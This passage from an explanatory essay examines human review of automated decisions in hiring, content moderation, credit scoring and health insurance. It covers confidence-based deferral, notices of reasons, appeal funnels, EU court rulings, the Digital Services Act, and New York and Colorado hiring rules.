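Sending low-confidence cases to people works only if most of the model's errors are among those cases. That was true in Bansal and colleagues' experiment with reviews, but some models assign high confidence to their mistakes as often as to their correct answers.

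*System Switch* (2026) compares several fast game-playing models that can hand decisions to a slower one. When one fast model handed over the 30% of decisions it was least confident about, accuracy rose from 56% to 75%. For two others, selecting decisions to hand over by confidence was no better than selecting them at random, although these two were the most accurate of the models not trained for the game. A deployer therefore can't infer from a model's accuracy that its confidence will identify its errors. Handing cases over also helps only if the recipient decides them more accurately. When a model trained for the game passed decisions to a weaker one, accuracy never rose above the trained model's accuracy alone.

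Tonneau and colleagues found that, among the 0.5% of tweets that the best moderation models scored as most hateful, 38% were merely offensive, meaning they contained profanity or aggression but did not attack a protected group. The models also gave high scores to some tweets that quoted hate speech without endorsing it. A platform that automatically removed everything above a very high cut-off would delete these tweets, while its moderators reviewed lower-scoring ones. GPT-5.1, a general-purpose language model released in 2025, caught most hateful tweets only by flagging many harmless ones as well.

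Such errors also occur at the low end of the scale. If the software doesn't recognise an applicant's previous job title, it might give him a clearly low score of 30 instead of a borderline 61. A company that has people review only applications scoring between 55 and 65 would miss the error at 30, though it would have caught it at 61.

Models trained to hand over cases to people can also leave many rare conditions for the software to decide. Pesenti and colleagues tested three methods on chest X-rays, with collapsed lungs as the rare class, at about 3% of the training images. When the software handed over about a tenth of all images, it passed on between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs, depending on the method. People therefore saw far more of them than they would in a random sample of the same size, but the software still decided more than half alone.

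The mix of cases in the queue can also affect how well people judge them. In a second experiment, 226 participants each classified 150 galaxy images that a model had handed over. Those who saw mostly one type of galaxy were less accurate on that type than people who saw a more even mix. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that the participants expected variety and began to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer. A moderator who has just removed 20 posts in a row might hesitate over the next, although the experiment did not test professionals. The result suggests that developers should measure people's accuracy on the actual queue, rather than assume, as they often do, that it stays the same whatever the software sends them.

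Confident errors are also hard to correct by retraining. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that hand cases to overloaded experts and learn from human feedback that arrives late and only for some cases. If people review only doubtful cases, the developer gets new labels only for those, so the model can improve near the cut-off for years and keep making the same mistakes far from it. Reviewing a random sample of confident decisions would supply the missing labels. At six minutes per decision, as in the worked example, reviewing a hundred would take ten hours.

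## What the person affected is told

Reviewing a random sample of rejected applications will find only some of the good applicants whom hiring software wrongly rejects. Applicants can point out other mistakes because they know their own work history, but only if the company tells them enough to recognise a mistake. A notice of reasons can contain six kinds of information, each with a different use.

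| What the company tells the applicant | What he can do with it |
|---|---|
| It used software | Ask for an explanation |
| The software decided, or only advised a recruiter | Work out whether anyone has read his application |
| The main factors behind the result | Dispute one, or improve it before he applies again |
| The data the software used | Correct a wrong date or a missing job |
| His score and the cut-off | See how close he came |
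| How to object, and by when | Object |

A score by itself is of little use to the person it affects. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* (March 2026), a set of recommendations, includes an example of bad practice. A driver receives a text message saying that he is above the local fraud threshold and giving the percentage of workers in the same category. The message doesn't mention the seven failed trips that put him there, so he has nothing to dispute.

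### Two notices for the application that scored 61

The company could send the logistics applicant this email:

> Thank you for applying for the position of logistics coordinator. After careful consideration, we have decided to proceed with candidates whose experience more closely matches our needs. We wish you every success.

Or it could send this one:

> We are not inviting you to an interview for the logistics coordinator position. Software scored your application 61 out of 100, based on your CV and your answers on our form. Our recruiter reads applications that score 65 or more, so nobody has read yours. The software found no experience with customs paperwork. With one year of it, your score would have been 68. If you have this experience, or we have missed something else, please reply by 20 March and a recruiter will read your application.

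The first email is misleading because nobody considered the application. The applicant will probably assume that a person compared him with the others and decided he had too little experience. He may apply elsewhere with the same CV and fail for the same reason. The second email lets him correct the software's mistake in a one-line reply. An applicant who does lack the experience learns from it that objecting on this point would be a waste of time.

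The second email takes the company more work. If 5% of the 1,700 rejected applicants replied and each reply took six minutes, the recruiter would need eight and a half hours. The company would also have to work out the 68 by changing that one fact and running the software again. If the platform scores identical CVs differently, the company would need several runs before it could promise anything.

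The second email follows much of what Privacy International recommends. The group wrote its recommendations for companies that manage drivers and couriers through apps, but considers them suitable for other employers too. It wants every decision labelled as fully automated, supported by an algorithm or made without one. If people took part, the notice should state what each of them did, when, and using what information. It should also give a human contact and the factors that decided the outcome or would have changed it. Reasons should be specific. For example, a notice should tell a courier how many deliveries he was expected to make on a given date and how many he made, not just that he was slow.

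Workers cannot get some of the recommended information unless the company provides it. If a company suspends a driver on suspicion of faking his location, Privacy International wants it to disclose whether other drivers were having location problems with the app at the time. Privacy International is a campaign group, and it offers worked examples of its proposals but no trial of whether workers who receive such notices get more errors corrected.

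### The customer with a good score and no contract

In some cases, EU law already gives people a right to an explanation. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. Yet the score the firm sent her showed very good credit standing. The firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more.

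An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not explained enough, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling. CK went to another court, which asked an expert what information CK needed. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned her for each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule. The court then asked the EU's highest court what the law required.

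In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitled CK to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not readily understand either. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. If the Austrian court confirms that the score behind the refusal differed from the one CK received, the firm must explain the difference.

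The GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions, and the Court reasoned that they can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons. It suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The sentence about a score of 68 in the second email gives this kind of explanation.

The ruling does not include a model notice, because the Austrian court still had to decide what CK should receive. The right it interprets applies only when a person asks and the decision was based solely on automated processing. Companies must tell people about such processing when collecting their data, but applicants can easily miss a line in a privacy policy. In the UK, a brief reference buried in a general privacy notice is unlikely to satisfy the regulator, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026).

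### Billions of reasons for removing posts

Online platforms have to explain their decisions without waiting for a request. Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a service that restricts a user's content or account must send a statement of reasons. It has to cover:

- the restriction, including where it applies and for how long, if relevant
- the facts behind the decision
- any use of automated means
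- the law or contract term, and why the content falls under it
- how the user can seek redress.

The statement must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that the Act sets no benchmark for this, so platforms decide how much detail to give.

Platforms must also send a copy of each statement, without personal data, to the European Commission's public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026. Researchers study these copies rather than the messages users receive. This matters most for redress, because the database has no field for it. A user may have received a link to an appeal form that does not appear in the public copy.

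The grounds in the database are often vague. Ranucci and colleagues cite an estimate that over 99.8% of statements rely on the platform's own terms instead of a law. A contract term can be as precise as a law, but many statements use the catch-all category "scope of platform service", which can cover anything from nudity to the wrong language. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.58 billion statements from the eight largest social media platforms in 2024. On average, the platforms used this category for 41% of their statements, down from 43% in the database's early months. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and TikTok never filled in any of the optional fields that could have added detail.

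The form may be partly to blame. Ranucci and colleagues note that its catch-all category for breaches of a platform's terms includes nudity and prohibited goods, which overlap with more specific categories, so a platform can choose the vaguer option and still be accurate. Most of the other categories describe harms, so a platform that suspends a seller for failing an identity check has no obvious category to choose. The researchers suggest adding a required field for the kind of rule the user broke.

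A specific category still doesn't explain why a particular post broke the rule. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined 25 statements from 25 platforms. In 18, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, and a stricter reading raised that to 24. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Two statements were much more useful. One named two permissions that a browser extension requested but did not use, which tells its developer what to remove. The other told a host that updating their registration information would let them offer short stays again. The numbers only roughly indicate how often explanations are missing, because 23 of the statements came from a single day and a language model did the coding, which Brandes checked.

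The newest large study casts doubt on what platforms declare about automation. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own transparency reports.

| Platform | Automation declared in the database | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91% of statements fully automated | Its own report gives a fairly similar picture |
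| Facebook and Instagram | No statements fully automated | Meta's reports describe extensive automated moderation |
| Pinterest | 99% detected by people, then decided with partial automation | Its own report gives very high levels of full automation |
| X | Nearly all manual | Nearly all decisions came on the day the content appeared |

Totals such as the 43% of decisions that were fully automated therefore depend on how each platform interprets the question. If the statements sent to users contain the same declarations, some people will believe a moderator judged their post when software did.

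Many decisions also seem to be missing from the database. X reported 20.9 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, but submitted no statements for them. YouTube reported 30 million such actions on users' content and submitted about 170,000 statements. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell whether the transparency reports or the database is more accurate, because platforms may count actions differently. The figures also don't show whether the users received a statement. The Commission had introduced common templates for the transparency reports in July 2025, which made these comparisons easier, but the two sources still disagreed.

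### New York's missing notices

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, allows employers to use an automated employment decision tool only if an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public and candidates have received certain notices, including that the tool will be used. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law leaves much of the audit's content unspecified. An employer can also comply fully without telling rejected applicants why they were rejected.

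Few employers appear to have posted audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, 267 of them had open jobs covered by the city's rules. The students found audit reports from 14 and notices from 12, or about 4%. The researchers then asked employers to correct any errors.

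The other 255 did not necessarily break the law. It applies only when software plays a predominant role in the decision, as Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains. An employer whose managers play that role owes no notice. A company whose recruiter approves rejections in batches might still claim that she makes the decisions. An applicant who finds no notice can't tell whether the employer uses no software, considers itself exempt or is ignoring the law.

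The city's enforcement agency had the same difficulty. The New York State Comptroller audited its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective". RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies, while the agency had found one. The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the agency struggled most when employers did not disclose their use of AI. Applicants who don't know that software screened them have little reason to complain. The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

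### Trade secrets, gaming and overload

Companies often object that explanations would reveal trade secrets. In CK's case, the Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming secrecy must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that national law can't exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law did. This procedure protects both sides, but it is slow, and few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 contract for as long as CK did. The European ruling came more than five years after CK's first court victory.

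The second email reveals only one factor, a score and a cut-off, though a competitor who collected thousands of such emails might be able to estimate how the software weighs different facts. The objection therefore applies more strongly to sending every applicant a full breakdown than to giving each the main reason.

Explanations could also help people game the system. If applicants learn that customs experience adds seven points, some will claim it falsely. But they can already guess what the software rewards from the job advertisement, as the high scores of the ChatGPT-written CVs in Privacy International's test suggest. A recruiter can check the claim by asking about customs paperwork in an interview. If adding two words to a CV is enough to get someone hired, the company needs better checks, whether or not it keeps its scoring secret.

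Gaming is a more serious concern when people are trying to avoid detection. Privacy International wants companies to tell a driver who fails an identity check how closely his photo must match the stored one. That would help an honest driver challenge the result, but also help an impostor work out how close he was to passing. A company could instead tell the driver that the photo did not match, offer another way to prove his identity, and keep the threshold secret. Similarly, a platform can tell a user which words broke which rule without revealing what led its software to check the post.

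People may not read long explanations, and the expert's list in CK's case would have overwhelmed most customers. A company can put the main reason in the email and the rest behind a link. But recruiters seldom open the links in their own reports, and applicants may not open theirs either, so anything a person is likely to dispute belongs in the email itself.

Even a short explanation can mislead a rejected applicant if it is persuasive but wrong, as written explanations misled people in the experiments. Unlike those participants, who were judging strangers from short profiles, the applicant can check the reason against his own experience, such as whether he has ever filled in a customs form.

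## How the design of an appeal decides which errors are corrected

An applicant who can see that the software missed his customs experience still has to get someone to correct the mistake. He must learn that he can appeal, find the form, and explain what went wrong, perhaps with proof such as a letter from his old employer. His appeal must reach someone who can change the decision, and the answer must arrive before another candidate gets the job.

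Some people drop out at every step of an appeal. An applicant who gets a vague rejection email may not know there is anything to appeal. If he does, he may give up when the form asks for a reference number from an email he has deleted. If the form offers a list of reasons but no text box, he can't mention his former job title. Other people use the wrong form. Automattic's *Report Appeals*, a page of figures from the company behind WordPress.com, says that the appeals it classes as invalid are typically new reports or new appeals that don't address an earlier report. Even a convincing appeal fails if it goes to a recruiter who can't reopen the vacancy.

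### How 1,000 errors become 96 corrections

Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 decisions against people, and 1,000 of those decisions are wrong. Suppose also that 12% of the people it treated wrongly appeal, and 80% of those who appeal win.

| Step | Share who get through | People left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that they can appeal | 60% | 600 |
| Find the form and start it | 50% | 300 |
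| Explain the error and send the form | 40% | 120 |
| Win | 80% | 96 |

The organisation corrects 96 errors and leaves 904 uncorrected. If a quarter of the corrections come too late to help, only 72 people benefit.

The organisation would correct more errors by improving the form than by improving its reviewers. If reviewers recognised every error that reached them, they would correct 120, only 24 more than before. If everyone who started the form finished it, and won as often as those who already finish it, the organisation would correct 240.

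The 80% success rate cannot be used to estimate how many of the original decisions were wrong. If the organisation had made 2,000 errors instead of 1,000, and people had appealed and won at the same rates, 80% of appeals would still have succeeded. If 180 people it had treated correctly also appealed and lost, the success rate would fall to 32% (96 out of 300), even though the organisation would have made and corrected the same number of errors. To estimate its error rate, the organisation would have to review a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody appealed.

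### Denied care in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the American public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Its insurers require prior authorization for many expensive treatments, which means they will pay only if they have approved the treatment in advance. KFF, a health policy organisation, gives the figures for appeals in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

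| Stage | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million (7.7% of requests) |
| Appealed | about 470,000 (11.5% of denials) |
| Overturned in full or in part | about 380,000 (80.7% of appeals) |

About 3.6 million denials stood without an appeal. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the figures don't separate automated denials from human ones.

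The 11.5% is a share of all denials, so it is not directly comparable to the 12% in the invented example, which was a share of wrong ones. Nobody knows how many of the 4.1 million denials were wrong. The share that would have been reversed on appeal could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the patients who accepted a denial would have won, to about 98%, if all of them would have.

KFF gives two possible explanations for the high success rate. The insurer may have been wrong to deny the request, or the request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. In the second case, listing the document as required on the request form could have prevented the denial and the delay.

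Success rates also vary with who appeals and what they appeal about. In traditional Medicare in 2022, people appealed only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and won 64% of those appeals. They appealed almost 20% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26% of those appeals. It may be that only people with strong cases appealed equipment denials, but a low appeal rate doesn't reliably mean that the appeals are strong. Among the Medicare Advantage insurers that KFF compared, Kaiser had both the lowest share of denials appealed (1.6%) and the lowest success rate (51%).

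In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). This doesn't show that appeals became less successful after 2024, because the newer figures leave out smaller insurers and urgent requests. Insurers had to publish only percentages, so one that reports overturning 0% of denials may have rejected every appeal or received none.

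If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to request it. Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and the federal marketplace for individual insurance have no such automatic review. Insurers overturned 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplace. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers examine their denials more closely at the first appeal. The three markets differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish that automatic review caused Medicare Advantage's higher rate of overturned denials.

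### Complaining to the platform

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users complain about moderation decisions, including decisions to leave up a post that someone reported. A platform may not decide these complaints by automated means alone.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have challenged 165 million decisions this way in two years and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Assuming platforms submitted 3.8 billion statements of reasons every six months throughout that period, users challenged roughly one decision in 90. This share is only a rough guide because the database has gaps.

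In the second half of 2024, users challenged 16 million removals by TikTok and Meta, and 35% of the challenges succeeded. That rate covers only the decisions that users challenged, but PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*, an article on a marketing news site, misread it to mean that more than a third of the platforms' decisions were unjustified.

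### Taking the dispute outside

Under Article 21, users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) gives a year of results. The centre began with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. Users pay nothing, and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2025) reported that the centre would charge the platforms a fee for each case.

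| Stage, April 2025 to March 2026 | Disputes |
|---|---|
| Received | more than 24,000 |
| Eligible | about 12,400 |
| Decided | 10,285 |
| Decided after seeing the content | 2,907 |
| Overturned after seeing the content | 1,714 |

Almost half of the disputes failed at the first check, because they either concerned a subject the centre doesn't cover, such as hacked accounts, or lacked necessary information. Users must also fill in the form in one of seven languages, which don't include Romanian or Czech, although people in Romania and Czechia have won cases.

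The biggest loss came later, when platforms failed to send the content for 7,378 cases within 30 days and the centre decided for the user by default. Users won 88% of cases including these defaults, and 59% of cases in which the centre's staff could examine the content. The 88% mostly reflects how often platforms failed to send the content. The Stanford article combines defaults and examined cases when it reports that the centre overturned more than three quarters of the first 1,500 decisions it ruled on.

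The 59% is an average across very different disputes. Of the decisions it examined, the centre overturned 63% of those to leave content up, 52% of those to remove it and 35% of those to suspend an account. If more people with suspended accounts got a proper review, the average might fall even if no platform became more accurate.

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts and saw the relevant content in fewer than 150. Some platforms told it they couldn't find the content, and others sent only the text of the user's profile. A default decision in the user's favour doesn't reopen the account, because the centre's decisions are not binding. Platforms must engage with the decisions in good faith, but they don't consistently tell the centre whether they have carried them out, so nobody can say how many of the roughly 9,100 decisions in users' favour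 had any effect.

Decisions took 65 days on average. In December 2025, a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, even though it was blurred as Meta's rules require. Meta restored the picture in March 2026. A wait that long might be tolerable for a photograph, but it would make an appeal useless for a post about next week's election.

### The Commission and Meta's missing text box

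On 30 April 2024, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta under the Digital Services Act, partly over the pages where Facebook and Instagram users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. Ireland's media regulator referred dozens of user complaints to the investigation, according to *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May.

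In October 2025 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act's rules on both reporting and appeals (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It objected to unnecessary steps in the reporting process and to "dark patterns", designs that confuse or discourage users. Article 20 requires a complaint system that helps users submit precise and well-supported complaints, but the Commission found that Meta's users did not appear able to explain why they disagreed with a decision or provide evidence. Someone who had quoted a racist insult to condemn it would have had no way to tell the reviewer so.

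A senior EU official called Meta's complaint process "too difficult for users to go through to the end" and said the case also concerned free speech and excessive moderation, according to a Guardian article reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2025). Meta replied, "We disagree with any suggestion that we have breached the DSA." It said it had changed its reporting options and appeals process since the law took effect and was confident that they met the requirements. The Commission's findings were not final, and Meta could examine the case files, respond in writing and propose remedies. A final decision against Meta could have led to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

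Meta proposed changes instead. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made them legally binding and gave Meta four months to carry them out, according to its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* describes the main changes.

| Part of the process | What the Commission objected to | What Meta promised |
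|---|---|---|
| Reaching the reporting tool | 11 to 20 clicks | Two clicks |
| Saying why content is illegal | A legal explanation | A choice of common categories, such as fraud |
| Wording | Prompts to consult a lawyer before reporting | No emotionally manipulative language |
| Appealing | No way to give reasons or evidence | A text box and up to three files |

Meta also promised to fill in the name and web address for signed-in users, and to separate reports of illegal content from reports about its own rules. A spokesperson said the changes would make reporting simpler and allow "more detailed appeals", according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier*. The Commission closed these two parts of the case without a fine or a final finding that Meta had broken the law. It is still investigating other matters, including deceptive advertising and the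 visibility of political content. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* reports that these were the first commitments the Commission had accepted from Meta under the Act.

The objections concerned things that anyone using the pages could observe, such as the number of clicks, the wording of a prompt and the lack of a text box, so an inspector could check them without access to Meta's moderation models. But the case still took 31 months from the opening of proceedings to the binding commitments.

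The press reports also describe changes to the pages' features, but not how many people finish or win an appeal. A text box will help only if reviewers read what users write in it, and it should matter most for posts whose meaning depends on context. In late 2024, 35% of challenges to TikTok's and Meta's removals succeeded. Meta's users probably had no text box at the time, which suggests that reviewers could recognise many errors from the post alone.

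The success rate of appeals to Meta could even fall after the change, if easier appeals attract more people with weak cases. A better measure would be the number of errors Meta corrects before and after the change, compared with its total number of errors, estimated from a random sample.

### What the reviewer of an appeal sees

When the logistics applicant appeals, what the second recruiter sees affects which errors she can correct. The original score could pull her judgment toward it, so the company might hide it until she has recorded her own view. The experiment with photographs of meals gives some support for hiding the score, although it did not involve appeals.

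Hiding the score won't help if the CV lacks the relevant fact. If a CV lists three years as an "export documentation clerk", a recruiter who knows the trade may realise that the job involved customs paperwork, which the software missed. But if the applicant left the job off his CV, she needs his explanation or a reference to learn about it.

A file with new evidence takes longer to read, and a recruiter who never sees the original score and reasons can't tell the developer what the software got wrong. One solution is to show her the file first, ask for her decision, and then show her the score and reasons. The company would then correct the applicant's case and also learn why the software failed.

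### Whether people consider human review fair

People affected by a decision may value a human reviewer even if she corrects few errors. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues studied this in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), using a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, based on one that the city of Amsterdam had proposed. They first interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes to holidaymakers. Some objected to decisions based on how other people had behaved, and wanted to be told clearly which rules they themselves had broken.

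The researchers then showed 223 online participants a description of the system. In one version, the AI's result led directly to a warning letter. In the other, a civil servant evaluated the result and decided whether to send the letter. Participants considered the civil servant with AI more capable and more benevolent than the AI alone. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average benevolence rating was −1.68 for the AI alone and −0.49 with the civil servant, which is still below the midpoint.

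Participants who rated the decision-maker's ability and integrity higher also considered the process fairer. Perceived benevolence made no significant difference after controlling for the other two. This suggests that a friendly message from a human reviewer would improve perceived fairness less than signs that she is competent and follows consistent principles.

Earlier studies had mixed results on whether human oversight makes automated decisions seem fairer. Yurrita and colleagues cite two in which adding a human supervisor made no significant difference. In a third, people considered the procedure fairer for simple tasks when a person evaluated the AI's output and made the decision. The supervisors in the first two studies had a more passive role, which may explain the difference.

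The participants in the rental experiment judged someone else's case, and the civil servant acted before the warning was sent, not on appeal. The participants also judged the process from a description, not from its record of correcting errors. An organisation could therefore score well in a survey of perceived fairness while leaving most of its mistakes uncorrected.

### When a rejected applicant appeals

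Evidence about appeals by rejected job applicants is mostly indirect. Judging by New York's missing notices, many applicants probably never challenge a score because they don't know it exists. Some places, including Colorado, have rules on human review, but these rules don't show how many applicants use their right to a review or how many of them get an interview.

The invented company can estimate how many of its mistaken rejections appeals would correct. Its random sample suggested that about 68 of the 1,700 applicants it rejected deserved an interview. If 12% of those 68 appealed and 80% of them won, six or seven would get an interview and more than 60 would not. With a rejection email that mentions neither the software nor an appeal, it might be that none would get one.

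Reading the appeals would still be worth the recruiter's time, even for those few interviews. If 5% of all rejected applicants appealed, she would have 85 appeals to read. That is less work than the random sample of 100 applications, which turned up only four people worth interviewing. But the company would have to answer the appeals before it filled the job.

One successful appeal can also help people who never appealed. If the recruiter discovers that the software doesn't recognise "export documentation clerk" as customs experience, she can find and read the other rejected applications that list that job title.

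## What the law already asks of the screen and the reviewer

In several places, the invented company would not be free to choose which rejection email to send or whether to offer a second review. The European Union and the United Kingdom already restrict automated decisions about people, and new rules in California and Colorado take effect on 1 January 2027. The laws differ most on whether a score of 61 counts as a decision when a recruiter makes the final choice.

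### When a displayed score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. Scoring firms had a way around this article because they could say that they only supplied a number and their clients made the decisions. The clients could then say that an employee had made each decision.

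The Court of Justice of the European Union closed much of that gap in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will pay their debts. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, known as OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the agency explained the method only in outline. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the agency's client "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

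The Court reasoned that people would otherwise have nobody to ask for an explanation. The bank usually can't explain a score it didn't calculate, and the agency would owe no explanation because it hadn't made the decision. The same reasoning could apply to a hiring platform whose clients reject almost everyone below a cut-off. The logistics applicant may not need this argument, because no person read his application before the rejection went out. It would matter more to an applicant whose recruiter clicked "reject" after seeing a low score.

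The Court did not specify how often a client must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. Agreement between scores and decisions can be a misleading measure of the score's influence. At the American university, admission rates rose with the displayed score, even though the score had little measurable effect on the officers.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, puts the burden of proof on the employer. It covers software whose output "materially influences" an important decision in areas such as employment, housing, lending and education. The output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or limiting the options. The state's Attorney General may adopt presumptions about when this happens.

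The Colorado Department of Law adopted its rules on 19 November 2026. Their main presumption is that a rank, score, classification or recommendation is a material influence if the employer reviews it before or during the decision (quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters). The October draft was narrower, applying the presumption only when the decision-maker saw the output and the decision matched it, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026).

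An employer can't avoid the rules by hiding the score from its recruiter. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that an output may also be a material influence if it filters, organises or narrows the information the decision-maker considers, or if the employer uses it to decide without meaningful human involvement. The invented company's cut-off would probably meet both descriptions, because it keeps the application that scored 61 off the recruiter's main list and the system then sends the rejection.

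### How an employer can rebut Colorado's presumption

An employer that wants to show a score didn't matter needs evidence about the person who made the decision. Staney lists what the adopted rules accept:

- She independently reviewed substantial information other than the software's output.
- She had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- She had the authority to conduct her own review.
- She had expertise in the subject.
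- The employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager hires the top person on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

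These requirements address several of the problems that experiments have found. Reviewers were harder to sway, or caught more errors, when they had other evidence, such as the records at the Allegheny hotline. Reviewers also need time, and a company that gives its recruiter one hour for 300 applications, or 12 seconds each, would struggle to show that she had enough.

But a thorough review doesn't prove that the score had no influence. The recruiter had read the application carefully, yet she rated it 64 instead of 72 because she had seen the software's score of 61. If the company recorded her rating before showing her the score, it would have much better evidence of whether the score influenced her.

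Decisions that depart from the software's recommendations are also ambiguous evidence, because the recruiter may have overridden good advice. An employer might encourage a few harmless overrides just to show them to the Attorney General. The overrides would be stronger evidence if the employer could also show that they corrected mistakes.

Businesses and consumer groups disagreed about the presumption at a public hearing on 26 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026), some speakers supported it, while others wanted the test to depend on whether the decision-maker had relied on the software. Those who objected were particularly concerned about cases in which software and an independent reviewer reach the same conclusion. The objection has some force, since a good recruiter and good software should often agree. But an applicant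 cannot see the recruiter's screen or records and could hardly prove that the recruiter relied on the score, while the employer can record how the recruiter decided.

The presumption determines only whether the law covers the software. An employer that fails to rebut it hasn't broken the law or discriminated against anyone, but it must give the required notices and offer the required review.

### Software that only organises information

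Senate Bill 26-189 excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. A related exclusion covers such uses only if the software doesn't also evaluate a person, for instance with a score or a prediction, in a way that materially influences the outcome. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) calls the exclusions narrow and concludes that most tools that evaluate a person will fall under the law, even if a human makes the final decision.

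The law would probably exempt a tool that sorts 2,000 applications by arrival date, but not one that sorts them by fit. The October draft rules would have covered a tool that ranked applicants from "strongest" to "weakest" without giving them numbers. Replacing the score of 61 with a list position or a coloured label is therefore unlikely to exempt the software from the law.

Summaries are harder to classify. Suppose software condenses each CV into five lines and leaves out one applicant's three years as an export documentation clerk. The recruiter sees no score or recommendation, so the tool might count as only presenting information. Yet the omission could decide the outcome, and she can't notice it without opening the CV. A phrase like "limited relevant experience" in the summary is an inference about the applicant, which gives the Attorney General a stronger argument that the law applies.

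Colorado's law also leaves out much of triage and moderation. It excludes content moderation and medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees. Most hospitals and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law are exempt except for employment decisions, but they must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports the Department of Law's view that the Act doesn't apply to state and local governments. On that view, the Act wouldn't cover a child-protection hotline like Allegheny County's.

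### What makes human involvement meaningful

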